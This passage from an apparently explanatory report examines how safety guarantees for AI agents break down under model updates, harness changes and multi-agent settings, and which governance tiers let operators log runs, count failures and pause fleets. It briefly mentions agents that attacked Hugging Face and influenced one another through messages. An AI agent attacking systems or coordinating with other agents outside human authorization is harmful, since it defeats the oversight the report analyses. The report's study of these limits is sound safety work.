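A new model version makes the probabilities in a contract unreliable, even if the contract's structure stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues accept that new runs are then needed to re-estimate the probabilities. A company that needs three million runs without a failure to support its claim and replaces its model every 90 days would have to complete more than 33,000 runs a day, and it would have the evidence only when the next version arrived.

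Changes to the software around a model can matter as much. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for recording important observations. On tasks of more than half an hour, where it should have helped, the notepad lowered the average score for six of the ten models and improved it for none. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

An operator could apply evidence from the old version to the new one by assuming that the new one is at least as safe, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Even a small risk per update adds up. If each weekly update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw within a year is 41%, and every agent in the fleet would receive the flaw at once.

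For gradual changes, Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far conditions drift from the original assumptions. This requires a way to measure the drift. Engineers can measure a robot's distance from a wall, but nobody has a comparable measure for the difference in meaning between two plans.

Their contracts also cover only a single agent. The user layer checks instructions from a human but not messages from other agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through such messages. Bensalem and colleagues propose another layer that would trace every instruction back to an authorized person, and they note that the calculation would have to account for failures shared between agents. They leave this extension as an open problem.

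### Who can collect the evidence

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies systems by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact through public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues argue that at each successive tier, the organization that deploys an agent can apply fewer of the controls itself.

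An organization that controls every agent can gather evidence for a bound on the failure rate by logging all runs, grouping those that share a cause, and starting a new count after each update. It can also pause the whole fleet when something goes wrong. In a federated system, an organization can do these things only if the shared rules require the other members to report failures and announce updates.

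In an open environment, an operator may not know which models its agents are dealing with, or whether two apparently separate partners run on the same model. Three million runs without a failure are then evidence only about the partners the agents happened to meet. If a supplier switches its agents to a new model the next day, the hazard may change without the operator knowing.
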